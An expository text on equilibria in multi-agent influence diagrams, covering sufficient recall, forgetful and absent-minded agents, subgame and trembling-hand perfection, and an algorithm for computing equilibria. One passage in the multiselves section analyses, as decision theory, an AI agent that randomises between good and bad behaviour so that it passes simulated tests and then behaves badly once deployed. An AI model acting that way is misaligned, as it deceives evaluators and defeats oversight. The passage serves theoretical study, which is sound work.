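If the coin lands heads, the first answer is always yes, and the second is yes half the time. If it lands tails and the first answer is yes, the agent must be following the second plan, so the second answer is always no. After a first yes, a behavioural policy would therefore need to say yes again with probability 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. But the agent has forgotten the coin, so both cases are the same decision context and must have the same probability.

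For this agent alone, the failure would be harmless. It could say yes first with probability 3/4, and after a yes say yes again with probability 1/3, which gives each pair of answers the same probability as before. But another agent's payoff might depend jointly on the coin and the second answer. The substitute policy would change how these two are related, which might change the other agent's best response. Converting a mixed equilibrium one agent at a time therefore may not preserve the equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues note that the example still has a behavioural equilibrium, but a proof that every game with sufficient recall has one must use a different method.

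### A proof for sufficient recall

Milch and Koller, who introduced sufficient recall, stated that it guarantees a behavioural equilibrium but did not print a proof. One way to prove it is to treat each decision as a separate player who receives the payoffs of the agent it belongs to. Every player then has one decision, expected utility is linear in each player's rule, and Kakutani's theorem applies to behavioural policies directly. (This is where the proof needs each decision to have its own rule. An absent-minded agent, who uses one rule at several decisions, contributes that rule several times to the same product.)

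An equilibrium among the separate players may not be an equilibrium among the original agents. Suppose an agent can stop and receive 1, or go on and choose between a good option worth 2 and a bad one worth 0. Its policy is to stop, but to choose the bad option if it ever goes on. Neither decision rule can be improved alone, because going on would lead to the bad option and the second choice never arises. But changing both rules would raise the payoff from 1 to 2.

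Koller and Milch's 2001 paper states that, for a single agent with perfect recall, rules that are each optimal given the others are optimal together, but the stopping agent is a counterexample. Their method of proof, which replaces rules one at a time, does work if every action has some chance of being taken, so we first require this and remove the requirement at the end.

The restricted game requires every rule to give every action probability at least ε > 0 in every context. Such rules exist as long as ε is at most 1 divided by the largest number of actions at any decision, and they form a closed, bounded and convex set. For each profile π, let F(π) be the set of profiles in which the rule at each decision is a best permitted one, given the rules in π at all the other decisions. These sets are non-empty and convex, and F has a closed graph, for the same reasons as in Nash's theorem. Kakutani's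 theorem then gives a profile π^ε in which no single rule can be improved by switching to another permitted rule.

**What determines the best rule at one decision.** Let decision D belong to agent i. As a function of the rule δ at D, the agent's expected utility is

constant + Σ_pa Pr(pa) · Σ_d δ(d | pa) · Q(d, pa)

where pa runs over the contexts at D, Q(d, pa) is the value of action d in that context, and the constant covers the agent's utilities that are not downstream of D. Neither the constant nor Pr(pa) depends on the rule at D.

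Suppose we change the rule at a decision that D does not rely on. The values Q(d, pa) stay the same, and so do the contexts that can arise, because every action is still possible. In each of these contexts, the best permitted rules give probability ε to every action whose value is below the highest and divide the rest among the actions with the highest value. The same rules at D are therefore best before and after the change.

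**From single rules to whole policies.** No agent can gain in the restricted game, even by changing all its rules together. By sufficient recall, we can list agent i's decisions as E₁, …, Eᵣ so that, among the agent's own decisions, each relies only on earlier ones. Let σ be any other permitted policy for the agent, and keep the other agents at π^ε throughout. Starting from σ, we replace the rule at E₁ with the one from π^ε. That rule is best when all the other rules come from π^ε. It is still best here, because the other rules differ from those in π^ε only at E₂, …, Eᵣ, and E₁ does not rely on those decisions. The replacement therefore cannot lower the agent's expected utility. The same argument applies at each later decision, since the rules before it already come from π^ε and it does not rely on the decisions after it. After r replacements, the agent has its policy from π^ε and is at least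 as well off as it was with σ.

**Removing the restriction.** Repeat the construction for a sequence of values of ε that tends to 0. All the resulting profiles lie in one closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges to a profile π*. Let σ be any policy for agent i, this time with no minimum probabilities. For each ε, we can adjust σ slightly so that it is permitted: at a decision with n actions, multiply every probability by 1 − nε and then add ε. In the restricted game, the adjusted policy does no better than the agent's policy in π^ε. As ε tends to 0, the adjusted policies converge to σ and expected utility is continuous, so

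EUᵢ(π*) ≥ EUᵢ(σ, π*₋ᵢ).

This holds for every agent and every σ, so π* is a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

For the agent who could stop or go on, the second choice now arises with probability at least ε, so its best permitted rule takes the good option with probability 1 − ε. Going on is worth 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 for small ε, so as ε goes to 0 the agent's policy approaches going on and taking the good option. Minimum probabilities do not help the agent who has to match two choices without remembering the first. If it tosses a separate fair coin for each choice, every action has probability 1/2 and neither rule can be improved alone, but the policy gives an expected utility of 1/2, while always choosing left would give 1. The two decisions rely on each other, so there is no order in which to replace the rules.

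### A gap in the published argument

According to Hammond and colleagues, Koller and Milch's 2003 paper implicitly proved the sufficient-recall case while showing that their algorithm for finding equilibria works. Fox's thesis cites the same result, Theorem 6.2, and adapts its method to prove the slightly stronger claim that sufficient recall guarantees a behavioural equilibrium that remains one in every subgame. The proof starts from the smallest subgames and adds one component of the relevance graph at a time. Fox asserts that, with sufficient recall, each step adds at most one decision per agent.

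A single step can add more than one decision for the same agent, even if that agent has perfect recall. Suppose a company sets a price and then, remembering the price, sets its advertising budget. It makes both decisions without seeing a rival's price, and the rival sets that price without seeing either decision. All three decisions affect both firms' profits. The company has perfect recall, and its advertising decision does not rely on its pricing decision. But each of the company's decisions relies on the rival's, and the rival's relies on both of them. All three decisions therefore belong to one component, and the step that adds this component includes two decisions for the company.

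The assumption matters because, with one decision per agent, linearity would let Kakutani's theorem apply directly to the component. If an agent has two decisions, the proof must also show that rules which are optimal separately are optimal together. Koller and Milch's algorithm, as they described it in 2001, does not need the assumption, because it passes each component to a general-purpose solver as a complete game, however many decisions an agent has in it. Their 2001 proof, however, assumes perfect recall. The proof with minimum probabilities covers sufficient recall and never divides the game into components, so the existence of a behavioural equilibrium does not depend on the faulty step.

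### Existence without uniqueness or a method

None of these theorems limits the number of equilibria. The job-market game has at least three, and even backward induction can produce different equilibria depending on how it breaks ties.

Backward induction constructs the equilibrium, whereas Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without locating it. Repeatedly switching to a best response may not reach one either. If the robot and the movie star took turns responding to each other, the robot would follow the star to one restaurant, the star would leave for the other, and this would repeat forever. The proof for sufficient recall is even less direct, since it needs a fixed point for each ε and then a convergent subsequence of these points.

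Finding an equilibrium therefore takes a separate algorithm. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2003) presents one for MAIDs that follows a path through a series of altered games and their equilibria. The algorithm always finds at least one equilibrium of the original game and may find more.

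## How can an equilibrium fail to exist?

A game can have no equilibrium in behavioural policies if one of its agents lacks sufficient recall, meaning that the agent's own decisions rely on each other in a cycle. Such an agent must have forgotten something, and Fox and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A forgetful agent does not remember something it observed or chose earlier. An absent-minded agent does not remember whether it has already decided, so it cannot tell its decisions apart and has to use the same rule at each of them.

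A forgetful agent and an absent-minded agent can have the same ordinary diagram, with an arrow missing between two of the agent's decisions. In the mechanised graph, a forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to several decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate random draw, so an absent-minded agent that randomises may act differently at two of these decisions even though it follows the same rule.

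### Forgetful pennies

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. In Fox and colleagues' version, Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves disagree, he forfeits. The table gives Bob's payoffs, and Alice's are the negatives of these.

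| Bob's two moves | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | −1 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | −1 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

Suppose there is an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Let p be the probability that Bob submits heads, q the probability that he plays heads when confirming, and r the probability that Alice plays heads. Her choice matters only when Bob's moves agree, so she prefers heads if pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q > 1.

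- If p + q > 1, Alice plays heads for certain. Bob's best response is then tails both times, which makes p + q = 0.
- If p + q < 1, Alice plays tails for certain. Bob's best response is heads both times, which makes p + q = 2.

Both cases contradict themselves, so Alice must be indifferent and p + q = 1. Bob is then equally likely to play heads twice and tails twice, so his wins and losses from these outcomes cancel. Only the forfeits remain, and his expected payoff is

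−[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = −[p² + (1 − p)²] ≤ −1/2.

But Bob can always get at least 0 from a pure policy. If Alice plays heads at least half the time, he can play tails twice, and otherwise he can play heads twice. His policy is therefore not a best response, and the game has no behavioural equilibrium.

Kakutani's theorem does not apply because the set of best responses is not always convex. When Alice tosses a fair coin, "heads twice" and "tails twice" are both best responses, worth 0 each. The behavioural policy halfway between them uses a fresh coin toss for each move, so it forfeits half the time and is worth −1/2.

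A game can have an equilibrium even if an agent's set of best responses is not convex. The lone agent who has to match left with left or right with right has a non-convex set, yet it has an optimal policy, as any agent playing alone in a finite game does. Bob also has an opponent who exploits him if he favours one side. He must randomise to be unpredictable, but then he will sometimes contradict himself.

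If Bob's penalty for the forfeit were any k > 0 instead of 1, the same argument would show that he gets at most −k/2, so there would still be no equilibrium. At k = 0 there is one, in which everyone tosses a fair coin at every decision. Letting Bob remember his first move would also restore an equilibrium, because he would then have perfect recall.

The game also has no approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain much by switching policies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares what a player in a two-player zero-sum game can secure when the opponent knows its policy in advance with what it can secure when it knows the opponent's policy. An equilibrium exists exactly when the two values are equal. Bob can secure −1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second. By the paper's bound, at least one player could gain 1/4 or more by switching, whatever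 policies the two use.

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) presents the original counterexample as a game tree. Fox adapts it into a diagram in which a player who contradicts themselves loses 2. Tewolde and colleagues turn it into a football penalty in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking.

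### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of absent-mindedness in 1997. A driver is on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and taking neither is worth 1. At an exit, the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. A mixed policy chooses between these two plans at the start, so it cannot be worth more than 1. But suppose the driver exits with probability e at each junction, independently. The expected payoff is

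4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²,

which is highest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3.

A forgetful agent gains no such advantage from randomising unless it is also absent-minded. Fox and colleagues prove that, against any fixed policies of the other agents, an agent who is not absent-minded has a pure policy at least as good as any behavioural one. Such an agent's expected utility is linear in its rule at each decision, so it can replace random choices with definite ones, one context at a time, without lowering that utility. The driver applies a single rule twice, so the payoff is quadratic in e and can peak between the two pure policies.

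Absent-mindedness can also prevent an equilibrium from existing. In another of Fox and colleagues' games, Bob's coin starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over. If he leaves it, he sees heads again, cannot remember having decided, and decides a second time. If he turns it over the second time, he loses 2 to Alice. Otherwise they compare coins as in matching pennies.

Let p be the probability that Bob leaves the coin alone each time he decides. The coin ends up as heads with probability p² and as tails without a penalty with probability 1 − p. Alice is indifferent only if these are equal, which gives p ≈ 0.618. Bob then expects −2p(1 − p) ≈ −0.47, but whatever Alice plays, at least one of his two pure policies would give him 0 or more. If Alice is not indifferent, she plays the side that beats Bob's more likely result, and his best response is to choose the other side for certain.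 So this game has no behavioural equilibrium either. The published proof reaches the same conclusion but wrongly sets p² = (1 − p)², as if Bob decided twice even after turning the coin over.

### Randomising once at the start

Forgetful pennies has an equilibrium once mixed policies are allowed. Bob tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to play heads twice or tails twice, so he never forfeits. Alice chooses by tossing her own coin. Each player's expected payoff is 0, and neither can gain by changing policy.

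Mixed policies are unwieldy because they need a probability for every pure policy, as the road game showed. They also change what the agent knows. Fox and colleagues represent the initial draw as an extra decision variable with an arrow to each of the agent's other decisions, so Bob observes the result of his draw both when he submits his move and when he confirms it. The result fixes both moves, so remembering it is as good as remembering the first move. Alice must not see the result, because she would then win every time.

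For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed policies from their study of forgetting. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) also warn that an agent with imperfect recall may be unable to carry out a mixed equilibrium. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) traces the preference for behavioural policies back to Kuhn's original work on recall.

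The objection is strong if the agent has no memory between decisions, but some agents forget only particular things. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the driver. A random number chosen before the journey contains no such information, so the assistant could keep it without breaking the rule.

The assumption is often easier to defend for a team. Teammates with limited communication resemble one forgetful agent, because each acts without knowing what the others have seen or done. If they can meet beforehand, they can draw a joint plan at random and each remember their own part. Two teammates in Bob's position could randomly agree on heads or tails, and later one would submit the move and the other would confirm it. If they never meet and share no source of randomness, they can only choose independently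 and have the same problem as Bob. In a repeated game, the team would also need a fresh secret draw for each round, since Alice could learn a fixed plan by watching.

An equilibrium in mixed policies rules out gains from switching to another mixed policy, but an absent-minded agent might still do better with a behavioural policy. The driver's best mixed policy, for example, is "never exit", which is worth only 1. Fox and colleagues therefore also consider behavioural mixtures, in which the agent first draws a behavioural policy at random and then randomises again at each decision. There are infinitely many behavioural policies, so Nash's theorem for finite games does not apply directly. But in 1952 Irving Glicksberg extended it to games like these, with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded sets of policies, so an equilibrium in behavioural mixtures always exists.

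### Multiselves equilibria

Another approach keeps behavioural policies but weakens the definition of equilibrium. Like the proof for sufficient recall, it treats an agent as a separate player, or self, at each decision. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the idea is that an agent in one decision context cannot influence what it does in the others. In a multiselves equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its choice in one context alone.

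Forgetful pennies has three of these equilibria. In one, every choice is a fair coin toss and Bob's expected payoff is −1/2. In the other two, Bob and Alice both always play heads or both always play tails, and Bob loses every time. Changing one of his moves would turn the loss into a forfeit, which has the same payoff. Changing both would win him the game, but a multiselves equilibrium only requires that he can't gain by changing one. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even for an agent playing alone. Suppose choosing left twice is worth 1, choosing right twice is worth a million, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Always choosing left is a multiselves equilibrium, because changing only one choice would create a mismatch.

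With absent-mindedness, the same context can arise several times in a single play, so it is unclear what changing one choice means. Tewolde and colleagues take two answers from philosophy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considering a new choice assumes that it makes the same choice every time the context arises. Under causal decision theory, it assumes that it departs from its rule only this once.

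An example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, brings out the difference. Developers test an AI agent in simulations that it cannot distinguish from real use. They run a first simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, a second with probability 4/5, and then deploy it. Bad behaviour in a simulation ends the process with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

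(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

Always behaving well is worth 1 and always behaving badly is worth 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43.

Suppose the agent's rule is always to behave badly, and it considers behaving well just once. With probability 0.8 it is in the first simulation, where passing would give it a 0.2 chance of being deployed without a second test and collecting 10. This contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6. With probability 0.2 it is already deployed, where behaving well earns 1, which contributes 0.2. The total is 1.8, less than the 2 it expects from keeping to its rule, so always behaving badly is an equilibrium in the causal sense. It is not an equilibrium in the evidential sense, because behaving well 55% of the time at every opportunity would be better.

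Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. If no agent is absent-minded, the evidential and causal versions coincide. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and proved that every finite game has a multiselves equilibrium of the causal kind. Evidential equilibria can fail to exist, as in the absent-minded pennies game. Bob has only one context there, so an evidential equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none. It does have a causal equilibrium, in which Bob leaves the coin alone with probability 0.618 and Alice plays the side that beats heads about 61% of the time. Bob's expected payoff is −0.47, although turning the coin over immediately would raise it to about 0.21.

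It is less clear how often multiselves equilibria are this bad in practice, and the recent experiments involve only single agents. Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark contains 61 problems. In the reported cases where a commercial solver established the best possible value, the faster methods that search only for causal equilibria also reached it. But Tewolde and colleagues construct other problems where those methods end up arbitrarily far below the best value. On random problems, Zheng and colleagues found that a standard local search reached the best policy in 71% to 88% of runs, depending on the problem's size and complexity.

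### Testing a particular game

The graph alone does not always determine whether a game without sufficient recall has a behavioural equilibrium. For example, forgetful pennies has the same graph whether or not a forfeit lowers Bob's payoff. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is computationally hard in general, but Zheng and colleagues give a method that either finds one or proves that none exists.

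One method for finding equilibria uses the fact that expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of a behavioural policy. It first finds a candidate profile in which no agent could increase its expected utility by changing its own policy very slightly. It then calculates each agent's best response to the others. If any agent can gain by switching to its best response, the method adds an inequality that excludes this candidate without excluding any true equilibrium, and searches again. For almost all choices of payoffs, it stops after finitely many rounds, either with an equilibrium or with no candidates left, which means that no equilibrium in behavioural policies exists.

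In forgetful pennies, the candidates are the three multiselves equilibria. Bob can improve on each by changing both moves, so all three are ruled out. If no agent is absent-minded, the method needs only one round, because it can include comparisons with every pure policy from the start.

Each step replaces a hard polynomial problem with a series of easier approximations, which quickly become slow to compute. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on one-player games with three actions per context, the average time rose from 0.02 seconds with two contexts to about 44 minutes with nine, even for the simplest polynomials they tried.

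Some restrictions on the game guarantee an equilibrium without a search. Zheng and colleagues note that a behavioural equilibrium always exists if each agent's expected utility is concave in its own policy, meaning that the average of two policies is worth at least the average of their values. The sets of best responses are then convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Some games with absent-minded agents meet this condition. For example, the absent-minded driver's payoff, 1 + 2e − 3e², is concave.

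For agents who are not absent-minded, though, the concavity condition is very restrictive. Their expected utility is linear in each context's rule, so any interaction between two contexts makes it curve upwards in some direction. Bob's payoff, for example, contains the term 2pq, which curves upwards when p and q rise together. Concavity therefore holds for such an agent only if its choices in different contexts contribute separately to its payoff. Even an agent with perfect recall can fail the condition, although its recall already guarantees an equilibrium. The agent who could stop for 1 or go on and choose between 2 and 0 is an example.

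## Which equilibria rule out empty threats and fragile choices?

Many games have several equilibria, some of which depend on an agent doing something it would have no reason to do. In the two-taxi game, the second taxi sees which hotel the first has chosen before choosing its own. Each cell gives the first taxi's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second taxi at expensive hotel | Second taxi at cheap hotel |
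|---|---|---|
| First taxi at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

Hammond and colleagues find three equilibria in pure policies.

| | First taxi's choice | Second taxi's rule | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Expensive | Take whichever hotel is free | 5, 3 |
| (ii) | Cheap | Always expensive | 3, 5 |
| (iii) | Expensive | Always cheap | 5, 3 |

Equilibrium (ii) depends on a threat. If the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would join it there and get 2, although it could get 3 at the cheap hotel. The first taxi therefore goes to the cheap hotel, and the second gets 5 instead of 3. The second taxi's rule in (iii) also contains a bad instruction: to join the first taxi at the cheap hotel for 1 when the expensive hotel would bring 5. Nash equilibrium permits both rules because each bad instruction applies only in a context that never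 arises.

In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection, a stricter standard for game trees that requires the agents' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that is itself a game. Hammond and colleagues extended the idea to multi-agent influence diagrams in 2021.

### Subgames of a diagram

In a tree, a subgame consists of a node and everything that follows it, provided that no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. In a MAID, a subgame starts from a set of variables that meets two conditions:

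- if a variable's mechanism (its decision rule, probability table or payoff function) is relevant to a decision in the set, the variable is in the set too;
- if a variable lies on a directed path between two members of the set, it is also a member.

The first condition ensures that nothing outside the set can change which rules are optimal inside it. The second keeps the probabilities inside the set consistent with those of the original game. We turn the set into a game by fixing the values of the outside variables that have arrows into it, so each combination of values gives a separate subgame. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself, and the smaller ones are called proper subgames.

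A policy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame, including those the agents never reach in equilibrium. A subgame is feasible if its fixed values have positive probability under at least one policy profile.

In the taxi game, the second taxi's decision and payoff form a set of this kind, with one subgame for each place the first taxi might park. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second must choose the cheap one, which eliminates (ii). If the first is at the cheap hotel, the second must choose the expensive one, which eliminates (iii) and leaves only (i).

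This result depends on which kind of relevance we use. Under the broader kind, which lets an agent do anything in contexts that never arise, the second taxi relies on the first. We could not then separate its decision from the first taxi's, so the game would have no proper subgame.

### Why a diagram can have more subgames than its tree

Fox changes the job-market game so that the firm cares about an applicant's education but not their temperament. The game tree keeps its shape and has no proper subgames. Because the firm cannot see temperament, each of its information sets contains one node from the hard-working half of the tree and one from the lazy half, so any smaller subtree would split at least one of these sets.

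The diagram no longer has an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff. The firm sees the degree, which is all it needs to know, so its decision and payoff form one subgame for graduates and another for non-graduates.

The extra subgames can eliminate equilibria that are subgame perfect in the tree. Suppose that the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, 1 for hiring anyone else and 0 for rejecting an applicant, while the worker's payoffs are the same as before. If the firm hires only graduates, everybody studies. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it is subgame perfect in the tree because the tree's only subgame is the whole game. But refusing non-graduates is an empty threat, since the firm would earn more by hiring them. The diagram has a separate subgame for non-graduates, so subgame perfection there requires the firm to hire them. The firm then hires everyone, and nobody has a reason to study.

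A subgame of a diagram can leave out later events, whereas a subgame of a tree always runs to the end of play. If an early decision does not rely on a later one, we can treat the early decision as a subgame of the diagram without the later one. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which four sets of variables yield proper subgames of the diagram, while the tree has none.

### Choices inside a component

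Subgame perfection adds no further restriction within a component of the relevance graph, because any subgame that contains one of the component's decisions contains all of them. An agent's decision rule may still be arbitrarily bad in contexts with probability zero, and an agent may choose an action that is optimal only if nobody makes a mistake.

The game between the two security agencies is an example of the second problem. If both agencies attack, each gets −2. If only one attacks, its victim gets −4 and the attacker gets 0. If neither attacks, both get 0. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both subgame-perfect equilibria, because the two decisions form a single component.

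Selten's second refinement, from 1975, tests whether an equilibrium can withstand small mistakes, or trembles. For every decision D, context pa and action d, choose a minimum probability ε(d, pa) > 0, with the minimums in each context adding up to at most 1. In the perturbed game, every rule must satisfy

π_D(d | pa) ≥ ε(d, pa).

A profile π is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if some sequence of perturbed games, with the largest minimum probability tending to 0, has Nash equilibria πₖ, one for each game, that converge to π. One such sequence is enough, so the equilibrium need not withstand every pattern of mistakes.

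If one agency means to hold back but attacks by mistake with probability ε, the other expects −2ε from attacking and −4ε from holding back. Attacking is better for any ε > 0, so mutual restraint is not trembling-hand perfect. If one agency means to attack but holds back by mistake with probability ε, the other expects −2 + 2ε from attacking and −4 + 4ε from holding back. Attacking is still better when ε is small, so mutual attack is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, although both agencies would prefer mutual restraint.

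More generally, in a two-player game, trembles rule out every policy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, as restraint is here. But this result depends on attacking a peaceful rival and leaving it alone both being worth exactly 0. Suppose an unprovoked attack reduced the attacker's payoff by some c > 0. Against a rival that attacks by mistake with probability ε, attacking would then be worth −c(1 − ε) − 2ε, and holding back would still be worth −4ε. For small ε, holding back would be better, so mutual restraint would survive.

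Trembles can also rule out some subgame-perfect equilibria in games with no cycles. In an example from Fox, a warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees its speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages.

| First robot | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Subgame perfection requires the second robot to patrol exactly when the first is quick. The first robot then gets 2 either way, so it may move at either speed. But if the second robot makes mistakes with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, the first robot expects 2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly, so only the equilibrium in which it moves quickly remains.

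### How the refinements compare with those for game trees

Trembling-hand perfect equilibria, like Nash equilibria, are the same in a diagram and in the corresponding tree, as Hammond and colleagues proved. Each context that can arise in the diagram matches one information set in the tree, so minimum probabilities carry over along with the policies. (The diagram may also include contexts that are impossible under every policy, and policies that differ only there count as the same.)

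A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, because every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, with payoffs that differ at most by a constant for each agent. The converse fails because the diagram can have additional subgames, as in the game where the firm threatens to refuse non-graduates.

### When a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists

If every agent has sufficient recall, there is at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. Fox's proof of this has the gap described earlier, but the proof with minimum probabilities can replace Fox's.

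The equilibrium π* from that proof is a limit of equilibria π^ε with minimum probability ε, so it is trembling-hand perfect by definition. It is also subgame perfect. Under π^ε, every context that could arise in a feasible subgame has positive probability, so each rule is the best permitted one in all those contexts. Nothing outside the subgame can change the values of the actions inside it, so the rules remain best when we fix the outside variables. By sufficient recall, rules that are each best in this way are also best together. So π^ε gives an equilibrium of the subgame with minimum probabilities, and in the limit π* gives an equilibrium of the subgame without them.

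The same reasoning applies to any trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. With sufficient recall, trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out every equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out, including those that fail only in the diagram's additional subgames.

Without sufficient recall, a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies still always exists, but Fox proves with a four-agent example that a subgame-perfect one may not.

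### A game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium

Two of the four agents, Alice and Bob, play forgetful pennies, in the version where a player who contradicts themselves loses 2. Bob is the forgetful player. The other two agents are Carol and Dan.

- Carol decides whether a message will report Bob's first move correctly or reverse it. She gets 1 if the message is correct and 0 if it is reversed.
- Dan sees the message but not Carol's decision. He guesses Bob's second move and gets 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong.

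In the diagram, Bob's two moves have no common cause and the payoffs that depend on both are unobserved, so neither the first move nor a message about it carries information about the second. By the s-reachability test, Dan therefore relies on Bob's rule for the second move but not on Carol's rule. Everything except Carol's decision and payoff meets the two conditions for a subgame. This gives one subgame in which the message is correct and another in which it is reversed.

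The game between Alice and Bob is a subgame too. In its only mixed equilibrium, Bob's coin toss at the start fixes both of his moves, so his first move reveals his second. Dan should guess the move the message reports if the message is correct, and the opposite move if it is reversed. But Dan cannot see which subgame he is in, so he has to use the same rule in both. No rule is optimal in both, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

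It does have a Nash equilibrium, in which Carol sends a correct message and Dan believes it. That equilibrium fails only in the subgame where Carol has reversed the message, which she would never choose to do.

Fox traces the failure to Bob's private coin toss. If we add the toss to the diagram as a variable C, with arrows to both of Bob's moves, there is a new path from Carol's rule N to Dan's payoff:

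N → Carol's decision → message ← Bob's first move ← C → Bob's second move → Dan's payoff

Dan observes the message, which is a collider, so the path is open and Dan relies on Carol's rule. The original graph did not show this dependence because it represented Bob as randomising separately at each move.

In the diagram with C, any subgame that contains Dan's decision must also contain Carol's. This removes the two conflicting requirements on Dan's rule, and the equilibrium in which Carol sends a correct message becomes subgame perfect. The original diagram's subgames are reliable for behavioural policies, but a mixed policy can create dependencies that make some of them invalid.

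### Refinements and the job-market game

Neither refinement rules out either pure equilibrium of the job-market game described earlier. Both are subgame perfect because the worker's and the firm's decisions form one component and the game has no proper subgame. Both are also trembling-hand perfect.

In (a), nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. If both types of worker study by mistake with the same small probability, half of the graduates are hard-working. That is above the threshold of 1/3, so the firm is right to hire them. The worker still has no reason to study.

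In (b), everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. For this equilibrium to survive, the firm needs a reason to reject the rare applicant without a degree. Let a lazy worker skip university with probability ε and a hard-working one with probability ε². The probability that a non-graduate is hard-working is then

q = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε),

which is below 1/3 whenever ε is below 1/2. Rejecting non-graduates is now the firm's best choice, and among graduates q is slightly above 1/2, so the firm should still hire them. Suppose the firm also makes the wrong decision with probability δ in each context. A lazy worker expects 3 − 5δ from studying and 5δ from not studying, and a hard worker expects 4 − 5δ and 5δ, so both types continue to study as long as δ is below 3/10.

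If both types skipped university by mistake equally often, half of the non-graduates would be hard-working and the firm should hire them, so that pattern of mistakes would not support (b). The pattern that does support (b) is still plausible, because skipping university in (b) lowers a hard worker's payoff by 4 and a lazy worker's by only 3, which gives a lazy worker less reason to avoid the mistake.

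## How are equilibria computed when decisions depend on each other?

Koller and Milch's algorithm splits a game into the components of its relevance graph and solves them one at a time. It extends backward induction to games where some decisions lie on cycles.

1. Give every decision a provisional rule under which each action has some chance of being taken.
2. Build the relevance graph with the s-reachability test and find its components.
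3. Order the components so that each relies only on earlier ones.
4. Take the first component and turn every decision outside it into a chance variable, with its current rule as its probability table. Find a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that remains.
5. Give the decisions in the component their equilibrium rules, then repeat step 4 with the next component.

We solve the road game from south to north. We start with the pair of plots at the southern end, while the owners further north follow provisional rules. The solved rules then become probability tables, which the owners of the next pair can use to predict what their southern neighbours will build.

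The choice of provisional rules does not matter as long as they give every action some probability, because no component relies on decisions later in the order. The earlier example, in which an agent can stop for 1 or go on and choose between 2 and 0, shows why this condition is needed. The algorithm solves the second choice first. If the provisional rule were always to stop, the second choice would never arise, so "take 0" would count as optimal there. If the algorithm picked it, stopping would then be optimal, and the agent would get 1 instead of 2.

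For agents with perfect recall, the final profile is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Koller and Milch's printed proof relies on the claim about separately optimal rules, which the example of the stopping agent shows to be false. The theorem still holds because the provisional rules assign positive probability to every context that could still arise, as in the proof for games without cycles.

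### Two timing experiments

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on the road game with three kinds of building and three kinds of land. Standard methods fail on this game even when the road is short. With four owners, the game tree has only 6,561 leaves, but a table of every combination of pure policies would need 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) entries.

Each tree the algorithm builds covers only one pair of owners. It branches on six variables: the two buildings to the north, the suitability of the two plots, and the two decisions. It therefore has at most 3⁶ = 729 leaves, however long the road is. Koller and Milch passed each tree to Gambit, a general program for solving games. For a road with 34 owners, a single tree for the whole game would have 3⁶⁸ leaves. Solving the game pair by pair took about 1 hour and 21 minutes, or just under five minutes per pair.

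Fox timed a similar method on a different family of games. One agent gets 1 if all the agents choose heads and 0 otherwise. The other agents form pairs that play matching pennies, and everyone chooses at the same time. Fox solved games with one, three, five, seven and nine agents, both as diagrams and as game trees, and averaged the times over seven runs. With nine agents, solving the diagram was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree.

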